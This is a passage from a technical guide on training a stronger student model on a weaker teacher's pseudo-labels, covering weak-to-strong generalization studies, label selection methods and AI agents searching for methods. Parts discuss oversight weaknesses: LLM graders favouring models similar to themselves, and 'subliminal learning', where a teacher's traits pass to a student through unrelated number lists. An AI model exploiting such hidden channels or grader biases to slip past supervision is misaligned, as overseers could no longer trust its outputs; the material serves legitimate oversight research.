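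Students outperformed their teachers in almost every setting, but by widely varying amounts. On the language tasks, the performance gap recovered (PGR) was above 0.2 even with very weak teachers, and often above 0.5 for the largest students. On chess, PGR was close to 0 with the weakest teachers and could exceed 0.4 when teacher and student were close in size. On reward modeling, it was usually about 0.1.

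A larger student recovered more of the gap on language tasks but less of it on chess. Some large chess students beat their teachers but did worse than the same model without fine-tuning. Burns and colleagues got better chess results by training a chain of models, each slightly larger than the one that labeled its data. The chain helped only a little on language tasks and not at all on reward modeling.

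### How much the students copied

Burns and colleagues measured copying by counting how often student and teacher gave the same answer on test examples. This agreement was often noticeably higher than the teacher's accuracy, which can happen only if the student repeats some of the teacher's mistakes. Suppose a teacher is right on 70% of examples and the student agrees with it on 80%. Even if the student matches every correct answer, at least 10 of those 80 points must be shared mistakes, so the student repeats at least a third of the teacher's errors.

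When the student was much larger than its teacher, longer training made it copy more of the teacher's errors. Its accuracy rose and then fell, often well before it had gone through the data once. At that stage the student was learning the pattern in the teacher's errors, not memorizing individual labels, since it hadn't seen any of them twice. On the language tasks, stopping at the best moment would have raised PGR by about 15 percentage points compared with training to the end, but finding that moment requires correct labels. Stopping when the student best matched held-out teacher labels left PGR 10 points below that best value.

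Larger students copied fewer of their teacher's mistakes than smaller students did, even though they had more capacity to fit them. Burns and colleagues suggest that a smaller model's errors may be hard for a pretrained model to reproduce from limited data.

They tested this idea by changing how easy the errors were to reproduce. In one experiment, on science questions, teacher and student were both linear classifiers on the same model's features. The teacher used only some of the features and the student used all of them, so the student could imitate the teacher exactly, and it barely improved on the teacher. When the researchers instead trained the student on correct labels that they had flipped at random until they were as inaccurate as the teacher's, the student was much more accurate than its labels.

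In a further experiment with fine-tuned students, the researchers added the teacher's answer to every example, in a sentence such as "I think this is correct. What do you think?" The student then only had to read off the label, and average PGR fell from around 0.2 to 0.002.

Copied mistakes may damage a student's features less than its answers. On a set of language tasks, a linear classifier trained with correct labels on the original model's features was 72% accurate on average. After the model was fine-tuned on a weak teacher's labels, the same kind of classifier reached 78%, compared with 82% for full fine-tuning on correct labels. Fine-tuning on the flawed labels had therefore made the correct classes easier to read from the features. The classifier was also noticeably more accurate than the fine-tuned student itself.

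### A loss that lets the student disagree

Burns and colleagues' answer to copying was an auxiliary confidence loss, which rewards the student for being confident in its own predictions. Let p(x) be the student's probability that example x is positive and w(x) the teacher's. Let h(x) be the student's own hard answer, 1 if p(x) is above a cutoff and 0 otherwise. The loss is

(1 − α) · CE(p(x), w(x)) + α · CE(p(x), h(x))

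where CE is cross-entropy and α sets the weight of the student's answer. This is the same as training on a single blended label:

(1 − α) · w(x) + α · h(x)

Suppose the teacher gives a sarcastic review a probability of 0.7 of being positive, and the student gives it 0.4. Ordinary training pushes the student up toward 0.7. With a cutoff of 0.5, the student's 0.4 counts as 0, so with α = 0.75 the blended label is 0.25 × 0.7 + 0.75 × 0 = 0.175. Training on that label pushes the student down, toward the correct answer.

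For the largest students, α, the loss's weight on the student's own predictions, rose steadily from 0 to 0.75 over the first fifth of training. With the weakest teacher and the largest student, this loss raised the median performance gap recovered (PGR) on the language tasks from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8. Agreement with the teacher fell, mainly on examples the teacher had got wrong. For smaller students, training with this loss worked slightly worse than ordinary training.

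The same arithmetic can also preserve the student's own mistakes. If the student wrongly answers "negative" and α is 0.75, the blended label is at most 0.25, however confident the teacher is. On the schedule for the largest students, α passes 0.5 after about 13% of training. From then on, the teacher's label for a review can't overturn the student's answer. That answer can change only through what the student learns from other reviews, or because the cutoff moves.

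The cutoff also assumes that the classes are balanced. Burns and colleagues set it so that half of each batch counted as positive, which suited their datasets. On a website where most reviews are positive, it would label many positive reviews as negative, just as a 50/50 split does with zero-shot labels. For unbalanced classes, they advise setting the positive share from the teacher's predictions, but a biased teacher would get that share wrong too.

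The study's setup probably made its results better than a website owner should expect. The models had probably seen similar tasks during pretraining, which would make the right answers easier to bring out. The researchers repeatedly checked their methods against correct labels during development, although they held back the full GPT-4 model and about half of the language tasks. Their teachers had also trained on correct labels, so most of the teachers' errors came from limited ability. A zero-shot teacher can also have a biased cutoff or the wrong definition of a class, and a student can easily learn either.

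### What later studies found

The basic result has held up with other models. EleutherAI, a research group that works on open models, used a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters to teach Llama 3 8B, and the student consistently outperformed its teacher across 21 language datasets. The group also tried other loss functions and several methods based on probes, mostly without success. Only a version of the confidence loss may have helped consistently, which is much weaker evidence for that loss than the jump from 0.25 to 0.8.

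In *Co-Supervised Learning*, Liu and Alahi (2024) varied the teacher's quality in an image task by training its final layer for different lengths of time. The student's PGR fell steadily as the teacher got worse. They got better results by using several specialized teachers and choosing, for each image, the teacher whose answer was closest to the student's latest prediction. That choice depends on the student already being roughly right.

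In a 2026 Anthropic study, two researchers spent seven days improving four of the most promising earlier methods. With a Qwen model of 0.5 billion parameters teaching one of 4 billion, they recovered only 23% of the gap. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, reports that AI agents did better on the same problem.

### Confirmation bias over two rounds

Retraining a student on its own predictions can make it more accurate overall but less accurate on one kind of review. Suppose the website's 49,000 unlabeled reviews include 1,000 sarcastic ones, all negative, and the teacher labels 600 of them positive. The owner keeps only the labels the teacher is confident in. Because sarcastic reviews are full of praise, the teacher is more confident when it is wrong about them. The filter keeps 450 of the 600 wrong labels but only 150 of the 400 right ones, so 75% of the remaining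 labels on sarcastic reviews are wrong.

The first student learns from these and labels 800 of the sarcastic reviews positive. The owner filters again, which leaves 600 wrong labels and 50 right ones. The owner then trains a second student on those, and it labels 950 of the sarcastic reviews positive.

| | Teacher | First student | Second student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarcastic reviews labeled wrongly (of 1,000) | 600 | 800 | 950 |
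| Share of wrong labels after filtering | 75% | 92% | – |
| Other reviews labeled wrongly (of 48,000) | 7,200 | 4,800 | 4,320 |
| Accuracy on all reviews | 84.1% | 88.6% | 89.2% |

The same process improves accuracy on the other reviews, because most of their confident labels are right. Retraining reinforces whichever label is most common in a group. The owner's test set would contain only about 20 sarcastic reviews, and overall accuracy would rise each round, so the owner could easily miss the damage.

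A model trained on its own predictions becomes more confident in them because the predictions are filtered or turned into hard labels. If the model gives a review a 0.75 chance of being positive, training on a soft label of 0.75 doesn't change that prediction, but a hard label of "positive" pushes it toward 1.

In *Meta Self-Refinement for Robust Learning with Weak Supervision* (2022), Zhu, Shen and colleagues measured how much self-training helps when the first labels come from rules. They fine-tuned a pretrained model on majority-vote labels, picked the best of five runs using clean validation data, and started ordinary self-training from that model. The table shows accuracy in percent, or F1 for the last two datasets, where the task is to find names.

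| Dataset | Rule labels | Model trained on them | After self-training | Clean-label student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 63.8 | 86.4 | 88.6 | 92.6 |
| IMDB | 71.0 | 85.0 | 89.5 | 93.2 |
| Yelp | 70.2 | 89.9 | 95.3 | 96.9 |
| TREC | 60.8 | 69.0 | 76.0 | 96.7 |
| Yorùbá news | 58.1 | 65.4 | 67.3 | 77.2 |
| Hausa news | 47.9 | 46.7 | 49.2 | 81.6 |
| CoNLL-03 | 60.4 | 69.7 | 69.9 | 92.3 |
| OntoNotes | 58.9 | 68.3 | 64.1 | 85.7 |

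On the top three datasets, where the starting model was already good, self-training closed much of the gap to the clean-label student. On the name-finding tasks, it had no effect or made results worse. On TREC, it added seven points but left a gap of more than 20.

Zhu and colleagues sorted the errors on three of the harder datasets. Models trained on rule labels differed from models trained on clean labels mainly because they repeated wrong rule labels more often, and they seldom rejected right ones. COSINE, a stronger self-training method that relies on confident predictions, reduced the copied errors on TREC but hardly changed them on Hausa news or CoNLL-03. Even its most confident predictions on the hard tasks were often wrong, so raising the confidence threshold couldn't fix the problem. Co-training had a similar problem on CB, where its two models came to make nearly the same predictions.

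### Errors the two models already share

If the student already makes the teacher's mistakes before training, comparing the two won't reveal them. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured this overlap. In its simplest form, for two classes and hard answers, their measure starts from how often two models are both right or both wrong, and subtracts the rate expected by chance:

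similarity = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

Suppose teacher and student are each 80% accurate. If their errors were independent, both would be right on 64% of examples and both wrong on 4%, so their expected agreement would be 68%. If they are instead both wrong on 14%, they are both right on 74%, and their observed agreement is 88%. The similarity is (0.88 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68), or about 0.63. The full measure also uses the models' probabilities, and with more than two options it counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement.

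Goel and colleagues paired four teachers of 1 to 3 billion parameters with three students of 7 to 9 billion on 15 of the language tasks from Burns and colleagues' study. They trained the students with the confidence loss. The more similar a teacher and student were before training, the less the student gained (a correlation of −0.85). The correlation shrank to −0.35 when they controlled for the accuracy gap, so much of it reflects differences in accuracy.

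On average, the students were 75.1% accurate before training on their teachers' pseudo-labels and 82.5% after, compared with 79.2% for the teachers and 86.3% for students trained on clean labels. When the teacher was wrong and the clean-label student was right, the pseudo-label student was right 71.9% of the time, so it still repeated the teacher's mistake on more than a quarter of the examples it was capable of getting right. When the teacher was right and the clean-label student was wrong, the pseudo-label student was right 42.2% of the time, which suggests that a teacher with different strengths can also give the student knowledge it lacks.

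More capable models may offer less of that difference. Goel and colleagues tested 130 language models on two sets of difficult multiple-choice questions, grouping them by accuracy and comparing only pairs from different developers. The more accurate the models were, the more their mistakes overlapped, even after the correction for chance. Harder questions explained little of the trend. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and all the results are correlations. Nobody has found a way to make a model less similar without making it less capable, which would be needed to show that similarity itself reduces the gain.

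Shared errors also make it risky to have another language model check the pseudo-labels. Goel and colleagues asked nine models to grade other models' written answers without an answer key, and each gave higher grades to models that resembled it, even after controlling for accuracy. For example, a large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a large Llama model's, although the Llama model was ten points more accurate on a multiple-choice version of the test.

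### When the data changes

A teacher that does well on the data it learned from can still pass on serious errors when the mix of examples changes. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* analyzes this problem in data where a misleading shortcut works for a majority group but fails for a minority group. A standard example is Waterbirds, a set of photographs in which most water birds appear in front of water and most land birds in front of land, so a classifier can do well by using the background.

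The result depends on three shares. Let a be the minority's share of the labeled data the teacher trained on, u its share of the unlabeled data, and t its share of the test data. The paper works out the student's gain for linear models and squared error. With plenty of pseudo-labels, and a student that represents the groups in a completely different way from its teacher, the gain is proportional to

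g + m · [(t − a)² − (u − a)²]

Here g is the number of group features, such as background, that the teacher mixes into its predictions, and m measures how far apart the two groups are in those features. The g is the benefit of filtering out noise, and it is always positive. The part in brackets can help or hurt. For a balanced test (t = 50%), it comes to:

| Minority in the teacher's data (a) | Minority in the unlabeled data (u) | Value in brackets |
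|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | +0.16 |
| 10% | 50% | 0 |
| 40% | 40% | +0.01 |
| 40% | 10% | −0.08 |

When the two shares match, the student always does better than its teacher. In the bottom row, it does worse if m is more than 12.5 times g. More unlabeled data wouldn't help, because the formula already assumes plenty of it.

The teacher's labels are most reliable for the mix of groups it trained on, but the student learns from the average of those labels over a different mix. Similarly, a line fitted to a set of points is most reliable near the middle of the points, and its error grows with the squared distance from there.

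The second row shows, surprisingly, that collecting more minority examples for a teacher trained on few of them removes the advantage in the brackets, because the teacher labels those examples badly. Experiments on four image datasets showed the same pattern. When the teacher had trained on the original unbalanced data, the student's average gain was positive with equally unbalanced unlabeled data and shrank as that data became more balanced. With a teacher trained on balanced data, adding minority examples to the unlabeled set helped.

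The paper's remedy doesn't require knowing which group an example belongs to. After the usual training, the student trains again on the examples where it is most confident, still using the teacher's labels. It also switches to a loss that punishes confident disagreement less. If the student gives the pseudo-label a probability p, this loss is

(1 − p^q) / q

for some q between 0 and 1. Cross-entropy is the limit as q approaches 0. For a pseudo-label to which the student gives a probability of only 0.01, cross-entropy is 4.6, but with q = 0.5 the new loss is 1.8, so a wrong label has less pull.

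The second round improved accuracy in 67 of 70 comparisons. The average relative gain over ordinary training was between 4% and 12%, depending on the dataset, and the worst-performing group on Waterbirds gained 21%. Choosing confident examples helped in every setting, and average accuracy was 2.7 to 5.1 points lower without it. When the unlabeled data was balanced but the teacher's data wasn't, part of the benefit came from dropping minority examples, which made the mix of groups in the two datasets more similar.

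These tests used only image models with frozen features. Both the theory and the tests assume a teacher trained on labeled data with a known mix. A prompted language model has no such training set for the task, so the website owner can't calculate a. The owner can still look for a change in the unlabeled reviews, such as a new section of the site where sarcasm is common, and test the teacher on a sample from that section.

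### Why more labels may not lead to the truth

Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues (2025), in *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization*, ask whether a student would reach the correct answers if it had unlimited weak labels. They assume that a model first infers which hidden concept a question calls for, then answers according to that concept. A pretrained student can apply each concept but chooses among them in the wrong proportions, whereas the teacher gets the proportions right but applies the concepts badly.

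Fine-tuning on the teacher's labels then amounts to taking a weighted average of the pretrained student's prediction and the teacher's. Suppose the correct rating for a review is 10, the pretrained student predicts 14 and the teacher predicts 11. Every weighted average lies between 11 and 14, so no amount of pseudo-labeled data brings the student to 10. If the teacher predicted 8 instead, an average with one-third of the weight on the student would be exactly right, but finding that weight requires knowing the correct rating.

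They reach a similar conclusion about label refinement, in which the student sees some of the teacher's labeled examples and writes new labels. The method is limited by how well the student infers the intended concept. If it infers "judge the overall verdict" 90% of the time and "judge the tone" otherwise, a tenth of its labels will follow the wrong concept, no matter how many reviews it relabels.

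Somerstep and colleagues also describe a procedure that reaches the correct answers in their framework, so the data contain enough information and the failure comes from the training methods. But they consider the procedure too idealized for real tasks such as mathematical reasoning. In their test on school math problems, GPT-3.5 Turbo learned no mathematical reasoning from weaker models' solutions. Training it on refined solutions worked better, but not as well as training it on solutions from a capable model.

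The argument concerns only whether the student learns the correct labeling. A student that falls short of this can still outperform its teacher, as most of Burns and colleagues' students did. The more optimistic theories of Lang and colleagues and of Charikar and colleagues don't conflict with this argument, because they make different assumptions about the teacher's errors and the student's features.

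### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A student may also pick up something from its teacher that no one could find by checking the labels. Cloud and colleagues (2025) reported this effect and called it subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the setup. The researchers told a teacher model that it loved cats, had it continue lists of random numbers, and removed any output that contained anything but numbers. A student trained on the remaining lists then named cats as its favorite animal more often.

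Cloud and colleagues' explanation assumes that the student and teacher start from the same weights. Suppose the teacher's weights then differ from these by a small change δ. To a first approximation, the teacher's outputs on any input differ from the student's by Jδ, where the matrix J describes how outputs change with the weights. A gradient step that brings the student's outputs closer to the teacher's moves the student's weights along JᵀJδ. The dot product of this direction with δ is ‖Jδ‖², which can't be negative. So the student's weights move toward the teacher's, or at least not away from them, even when the inputs are unrelated to the teacher's mistakes.

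Later studies differ on how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues found it fragile. With LoRA, which trains a small add-on to a model instead of all its weights, the effect was strongest for medium-sized add-ons, and it disappeared with full fine-tuning. It also depended on the prompt. In one case, a Qwen student mentioned wolves in 9% of its answers before training. After training, it mentioned them in 50% when the test used the same system prompt as training, but in only 13% when the test had no system prompt.

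Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, did get the effect with full fine-tuning of a 160-million-parameter model. They also found it between models that started from different weights. In each comparison, they counted the students that preferred the chosen animal more strongly than any control student did. The right-hand column shows the median rise in the animal's probability among those students only.

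| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different architectures (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

Shared starting weights therefore aren't necessary, but the effect is much weaker between different models. In the Pythia models, much of the signal came from how often the teacher used each number. When Tang and colleagues drew numbers at random with the same frequencies, 40 to 92% of the effect remained in the Pythia models, but only 5 to 36% in the OLMo models.

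None of these experiments used class labels. A hard positive-or-negative label carries at most one bit of information about the teacher, far less than a list of numbers, although a soft label can carry more. In most pseudo-labeling projects, the student is also a different model from its teacher. The risk is probably greatest when the student is a copy of its teacher and trains on the teacher's full probabilities.

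## Selecting and correcting pseudo-labels

An owner who suspects that some pseudo-labels are wrong can drop or change them before training the student. Without clean labels, the owner has to use clues such as the teacher's confidence or the labels of similar reviews to guess which ones are wrong.

The sarcastic reviews from the retraining example are a hard test for these clues. All 1,000 are negative, but the teacher labels 600 of them positive and is more confident about those than about the 400 it labels correctly.

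### Ranking labels by confidence

Confidence selection ranks the labels by the teacher's confidence and keeps the most confident ones. Confidence can mean the probability of the most likely class, its margin over the runner-up, or low entropy. Entropy (−Σ pₖ log pₖ) is near zero when one class has almost all the probability. These measures give the same ranking when there are two classes, but can differ when there are more. For example, a text with probabilities of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.01 has a higher top probability than one with 0.45, 0.28 and 0.27, but a much smaller margin.

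The method assumes that confident labels are more often right, which isn't true of the sarcastic reviews. In the retraining example, the filter raised the share of wrong labels on those reviews from 60% to 75%.

Even when the assumption holds, a stricter filter leaves the student with fewer examples. Lang, Vijayaraghavan and Sontag (2022), in *Training Subset Selection for Weak Supervision*, work out this trade-off for two classes and random errors. Their upper limit on the student's error falls as this quantity grows:

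n · m · (1 − α − γ)²

Here n is the number of labels kept, m is the share of those in the rarer class, α is the share of positive labels that are wrong, and γ is the share of negative labels that are wrong. The table applies the formula to the film-review teacher from the earlier confidence-threshold example, assuming equal numbers of positive and negative labels and equal error rates.

| Threshold | Labels kept | Accuracy of the labels | Value of the formula |
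|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49,000 | 83% | 10,600 |
| 0.8 | 35,000 | 91% | 11,900 |
| 0.95 | 20,000 | 96% | 8,500 |

The middle threshold is the best of the three. The strictest one produces the cleanest labels but is worse than no filter at all.

A filter can also remove most of a class. Suppose the teacher is rarely confident about negative reviews, so the 0.95 threshold keeps 19,000 positive labels and only 1,000 negative ones. Then m is 0.05 instead of 0.5, and the value in the bottom row drops from 8,500 to 850.

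The owner can prevent this by ranking each class separately. *Progressive Subset Selection and Cascaded Consistency for Unsupervised Vision-Language Model Adaptation* (2026) does this for images. It starts with the labels that have the largest margins, balanced across classes, and gradually adds more. But separate rankings don't protect a group within a class. For example, the sarcastic reviews that the teacher labels positive count toward the positive quota.

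Filtering pseudo-labels sometimes makes little difference. *CARPRT* (2026), which uses zero-shot labels of images to decide how much weight to give each prompt, gained little from filtering those labels by confidence or entropy, and the gains varied between datasets.

### Comparing a label with its neighbors

The cut statistic ignores the teacher's confidence and asks whether similar reviews have the same label. Lang, Agrawal and colleagues used it to pick reliable labels for co-training. It works like this:

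1. Run every labeled review through a pretrained model such as BERT, which turns it into a list of numbers.
2. Link each review to its nearest neighbors, and give each link a weight w = 1/(1 + distance).
3. Add up the weights of a review's links to neighbors with a different label. These are the "cut" links, and their total is J.
4. Calculate the J that would be expected if the labels had nothing to do with the text. If p is the share of all labels that match this review's label, the expected value is μ = (1 − p) Σw, with a variance of σ² = p(1 − p) Σw².
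5. Rank the reviews by Z = (J − μ)/σ and keep the fraction β with the lowest values.

Suppose a review has five neighbors at equal distances. The weights cancel out of Z, so we can set them to 1. If half of all labels are positive and one neighbor's label differs from the review's, J is 1, μ is 2.5 and σ is 1.12, so Z is −1.34. The table gives more cases.

| Review's label | Neighbors with the same label | Z if 50% of labels are positive | Z if 80% are positive |
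|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 5 of 5 | −2.24 | −1.12 |
| Positive | 3 of 5 | −0.45 | 1.12 |
| Positive | 1 of 5 | 1.34 | 3.35 |
| Negative | 5 of 5 | −2.24 | −4.47 |
| Negative | 3 of 5 | −0.45 | −2.24 |

When 80% of the labels are positive, the cut statistic ranks a negative review with three matching neighbors ahead of a positive review with five. Neighbors seldom share a rare label by chance, so their agreement is stronger evidence that the label is correct. This makes the cut statistic less likely than a confidence threshold to eliminate a rare class.

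Lang, Vijayaraghavan and Sontag tested the method with 20 neighbors on seven text datasets from the WRENCH benchmark, using five label models and two students, BERT and RoBERTa. Selection improved accuracy in 61 of the 70 combinations, and the average gain was 3.65 points. The largest gain was on SemEval, where the task is to identify how two things in a sentence are related. Training on a selection of the data-programming labels raised BERT's accuracy there from 72.0% to 91.1%. Gains were often much smaller. With majority-vote labels, selection raised BERT's accuracy from 86.9% to 89.5% on Yelp but lowered it from 86.6% to 86.3% on AG News.

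These figures depend on having clean labels, because the researchers chose what fraction of pseudo-labels to keep using a validation set that averaged over 2,500 of them. Keeping everything was one of the options, so selection could do worse than no selection only when validation and test results differed. With 100 clean labels, the benefit was about the same. Without any clean labels, the best fixed choice was to keep 60% of the pseudo-labels, which gave a median gain of 1.7 points.

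The method assumes that reviews close together in the model's representation usually belong to the same class. Whether it catches the mistakes about sarcasm depends on where the representation places the sarcastic reviews:

| Position of the sarcastic reviews | Labels of their neighbors | Effect of selection |
|---|---|---|
| Among sincere praise | Mostly positive | Keeps the wrong labels and drops the right ones |
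| By themselves | 60% positive | Ranks both kinds low, with the wrong ones slightly ahead |
| Among other negative reviews | Mostly negative | Drops the wrong labels and keeps the right ones |

A representation that reflects sentiment should therefore work better than a general one, and it did on the IMDb film reviews. Selecting pseudo-labels with ordinary BERT raised the student's accuracy from 78.3% to 81.9%. Selecting them with a BERT model already trained on human sentiment labels from another dataset raised it to 87.2%, though the student was still ordinary BERT.

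Instead of dropping a suspicious label, one could change it to match the labels of neighboring examples. Lang, Vijayaraghavan and Sontag found that this mostly failed to improve the labels or the student. Where most labels in an area are wrong, relabeling makes the few correct ones wrong too.

EleutherAI got worse results from similar filters with an 8-billion-parameter student. It tried three ways of finding suspicious labels from the student's activations, including a vote among 50 neighbors, and usually dropped the most suspicious 10%. All three did worse than ordinary training overall, and so did relabeling. The students in the 2022 tests were much smaller and most of their labels came from crude rules, so filtering may have had more obvious mistakes to remove. A large student may also correct isolated mistakes during training, and a neighbor filter would then help little.

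Someone with several teachers can combine agreement between neighbors with agreement between teachers. Chan, Hajiramezanali and colleagues (2026) did this in *DC-W2S* for a model that judges individual steps of reasoning about gene experiments. They score each step by how closely its labelers agree, then average that score over the step's 20 nearest neighbors. They sort the steps into four groups by whether each of the two scores is high or low. They then pick examples so that each group makes up close to a quarter of the training data, rather than keeping only the most reliable group, because unanimous cases tend to be easy and would otherwise leave too few hard ones.

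They report competitive results with fewer labeled steps, but the language models that labeled the steps could see the correct final answer, which a zero-shot teacher can't. If all the owner's prompts misread sarcasm the same way, the sarcastic reviews would end up in the group that looks most reliable.

Li and Cai showed that cases with identical inputs and pseudo-labels can have different true labels, which suggests that this weakness is hard to avoid. When the teachers are consistently and confidently wrong about a group, the unlabeled data may look exactly as it would if they were right.

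### Learning when to trust the teacher

A trust function learns from labeled examples of a related task to recognize when the teacher is likely to be wrong. Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026), in *Trust Functions*, train one in three steps:

1. Run the teacher on a dataset with known answers and mark each of its answers as right or wrong.
2. Train a small neural network to predict that mark from the teacher's activations at the last token of its answer.
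3. Run the teacher on the unlabeled data, score each answer with the network, and train the student only on the answers with the highest scores.

The method assumes that the teacher's activations contain signs of a mistake, and that these signs look the same in the new data. For general-knowledge questions, the researchers trained the function on one multiple-choice dataset and applied it to five others. For chess, they trained it on some puzzles and applied it to others from the same collection. The table gives accuracy in percent for the largest student in each of two model families. All the training sets compared are the same size.

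| | Questions, OLMo2-13B | Questions, Qwen3-14B | Chess, OLMo2-13B | Chess, Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 43.1 | 52.6 | 28.5 | 6.9 |
| Student before training | 73.8 | 79.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Random pseudo-labels | 74.7 | 86.0 | 38.3 | 38.1 |
| Most confident pseudo-labels | 75.1 | 85.7 | 40.7 | 37.5 |
| Most trusted pseudo-labels | 80.9 | 87.1 | 41.5 | 44.1 |
| Clean labels | 81.2 | 87.0 | 54.5 | 39.9 |

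The students were already far more accurate than their teachers on the questions before training, so those columns measure what the pseudo-labels added, not whether a student could overtake its teacher. The trust function improved on confidence selection by a large margin for OLMo2 but a small one for Qwen3. It nearly matched clean labels on the questions, and with Qwen3 it beat them on chess.

Students trained on pseudo-labels can beat those trained on clean labels because the trust function selected their puzzles, while the clean-label students trained on random ones. When the researchers kept the selected puzzles but replaced the teacher's moves with the official answers, the Qwen3 student scored 43.6%, almost the same as before. The choice of puzzles therefore mattered much more than the remaining wrong labels, which were under 5% of all labels.

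The chosen puzzles were easier than average, which could have explained the gain. To test this, Uzunoğlu and colleagues picked random puzzles with the same mix of difficulty. Training on these raised a 1.7-billion-parameter student's accuracy from 22.1% to 24.8%, close to the 25.4% it reached with the trust function. But it lowered the 14-billion-parameter student's accuracy from 38.1% to 35.9%, so easier puzzles can't be the whole explanation.

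They also trained a chain of students on chess, with each student teaching a larger one. The last student reached 48.2%, compared with 39.1% for a chain without a trust function. Filtering each round with this function, which was trained on correct answers, may have limited the confirmation bias that makes ordinary retraining risky.

A trust function could catch some mistakes that confidence selection misses. If its labeled data includes sarcastic reviews, and the teacher's activations differ between sarcasm and sincere praise, the function can learn to reject confident positive labels on sarcastic text. It can't learn this from data without sarcasm. Because it removes labels without correcting them, it may also leave so few sarcastic reviews in the training set that the student has to classify such reviews from what it learned in pretraining or from other reviews.

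The functions worked worse when the format of the task changed, for example from multiple-choice questions to chess. They also don't show how many labels to keep. For that, Uzunoğlu and colleagues propose checking a small labeled sample from the new task. If n of its examples pass a threshold and a share r of those have wrong labels, then with probability 1 − δ the true share is at most

r + √(log(1/δ) / (2n))

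The owner picks the lowest threshold that keeps the upper limit on the share of wrong labels below a target. With 500 passing examples and 95% confidence, the limit is the observed error rate plus 5.5 percentage points, so a 10% target requires an observed rate of at most 4.5%. In the original demonstration, a 10% target left 16% of the examples. The guarantee holds for a threshold fixed in advance, so trying many thresholds on the same sample weakens it.

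### Using the teacher only where the student needs it

A pretrained student may already be able to label correctly many of the examples that the teacher mislabels. In *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Huang and Li (2026) therefore train a classifier to predict which questions the student can answer, and use the teacher's labels only for the rest.

They first give the student questions from a dataset with known answers, and train the classifier on whether it got each one right. The classifier's output is called P(IK), for the probability that "I know" the answer. On the new task, a question with a P(IK) above 0.8 gets the student's own label. Any other question gets a blend of the teacher's label and the labels of similar questions:

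new label = 0.9 · teacher's label + 0.1 · weighted average of the other labels

The average gives more weight to questions with similar representations. For example, if the teacher's label is 0.6 and the average is 0.1, the new label is 0.55. The blend changes labels only slightly, so most of the correction comes from using the student's answers.

The table shows accuracy in percent for a Qwen student with 14 billion parameters and a Qwen teacher with 1.8 billion. The datasets cover science questions (SciQ), yes-or-no reading questions (BoolQ) and common sense (CosmosQA), all converted to two classes.

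| | SciQ | BoolQ | CosmosQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 83.8 | 78.9 | 79.1 |
| Student, ordinary training | 88.1 | 80.9 | 81.4 |
| Student, auxiliary confidence loss | 89.5 | 82.5 | 81.3 |
| Student, also trained to predict P(IK) | 90.0 | 82.6 | 82.3 |
| Student, selective training | 90.6 | 83.4 | 83.9 |
| Clean-label student | 93.4 | 89.9 | 89.7 |

Selective training did best on all three datasets, but it relied on labeled questions to train the classifier. The student in the fourth row trained on those questions too, but didn't use P(IK) to choose its pseudo-labels. Selective training scored 0.6 to 1.6 points higher than that student.

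With GPT-2 as a much weaker teacher, selective training raised the student's accuracy on BoolQ from 65.9% to 68.6%, while the auxiliary confidence loss lowered it to 62.2%. The confidence loss strengthens the student's current answers on every example, whereas selective training uses them only where the classifier predicts they are right.

The method assumes that the classifier can predict which questions of a new kind the student can answer correctly. A P(IK) classifier trained on science exam questions separated questions a model could answer correctly from those it couldn't with an AUC of 89 on SciQ and about 80 on BoolQ and CosmosQA. On school math problems, its AUC was 48, slightly worse than guessing. Training on math problems raised that only to 69.

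Selective training would help with the sarcastic reviews if the student labels them more accurately than its teacher and the classifier's P(IK) scores reflect this. But if the student mislabels 800 of the 1,000 and the classifier still gives all 1,000 a high P(IK), the student's labels replace the teacher's and the number of wrong labels rises from 600 to 800.

### Methods found by AI agents

In the study mentioned earlier, which Wen and colleagues at Anthropic published in April 2026, AI agents outperformed two researchers at training a Qwen student on labels from a smaller Qwen model. The student had to predict which of two chat replies people preferred. The test data came partly from the same datasets as the training data and partly from different ones.

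The researchers had tuned existing methods, including training on the teacher's most confident labels, and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem in parallel for five days. They could design methods, train models, share findings in a forum and submit predictions to a server that returned the PGR. Their best method reached 0.97, almost the level of the clean-label student. The search took 800 agent-hours and cost about $18,000.

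The study describes five of the agents' methods:

| Method | PGR | How it selects or corrects labels |
|---|---|---|
| Contrast-consistent search with random refinement | 0.93 | Favors labels on which the teacher and an unsupervised probe of the student agree |
| EM posterior | 0.78 | Estimates the probability of each true label from the teacher's label and the student's own opinion |
| Overlap density | 0.75 | Keeps the half of the labels that fit best with the student's representation |
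| Two-stage curriculum | 0.68 | Trains on the most confident half first, then gently on everything |
| Epiplexity | 0.62 | Softens labels on which the student's loss falls little during training |

The main weakness of contrast-consistent search is that it can't tell true from false. The top method in the table handles this by choosing whichever direction agrees with the teacher more often. It then makes small random changes to the student and moves toward those that give confident answers that don't depend on the order of the two replies. It also averages the predictions of 16 students, which probably accounts for some of its score.

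**The EM posterior method** is a label model, like the Dawid-Skene model described earlier, but the teacher's error rates can vary from one example to the next. Applied to film reviews, it would begin by asking the untrained student about each review with several prompts. The answers give a starting probability π that the review is positive. The method then describes the review with a few clues, such as the teacher's confidence and how much the student's answers vary between prompts. From these clues it estimates two rates:

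- t, the chance that the teacher labels a review like this positive if it is positive
- f, the chance that the teacher labels it positive if it is negative

Each rate is a weighted sum of the clues, squashed to lie between 0 and 1. Since the teacher should label the review positive with probability πt + (1 − π)f, the method can choose the weights that make the teacher's actual labels most likely, without any clean labels. If the teacher labels a review positive, Bayes' rule gives

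P(review is positive) = πt / (πt + (1 − π)f)

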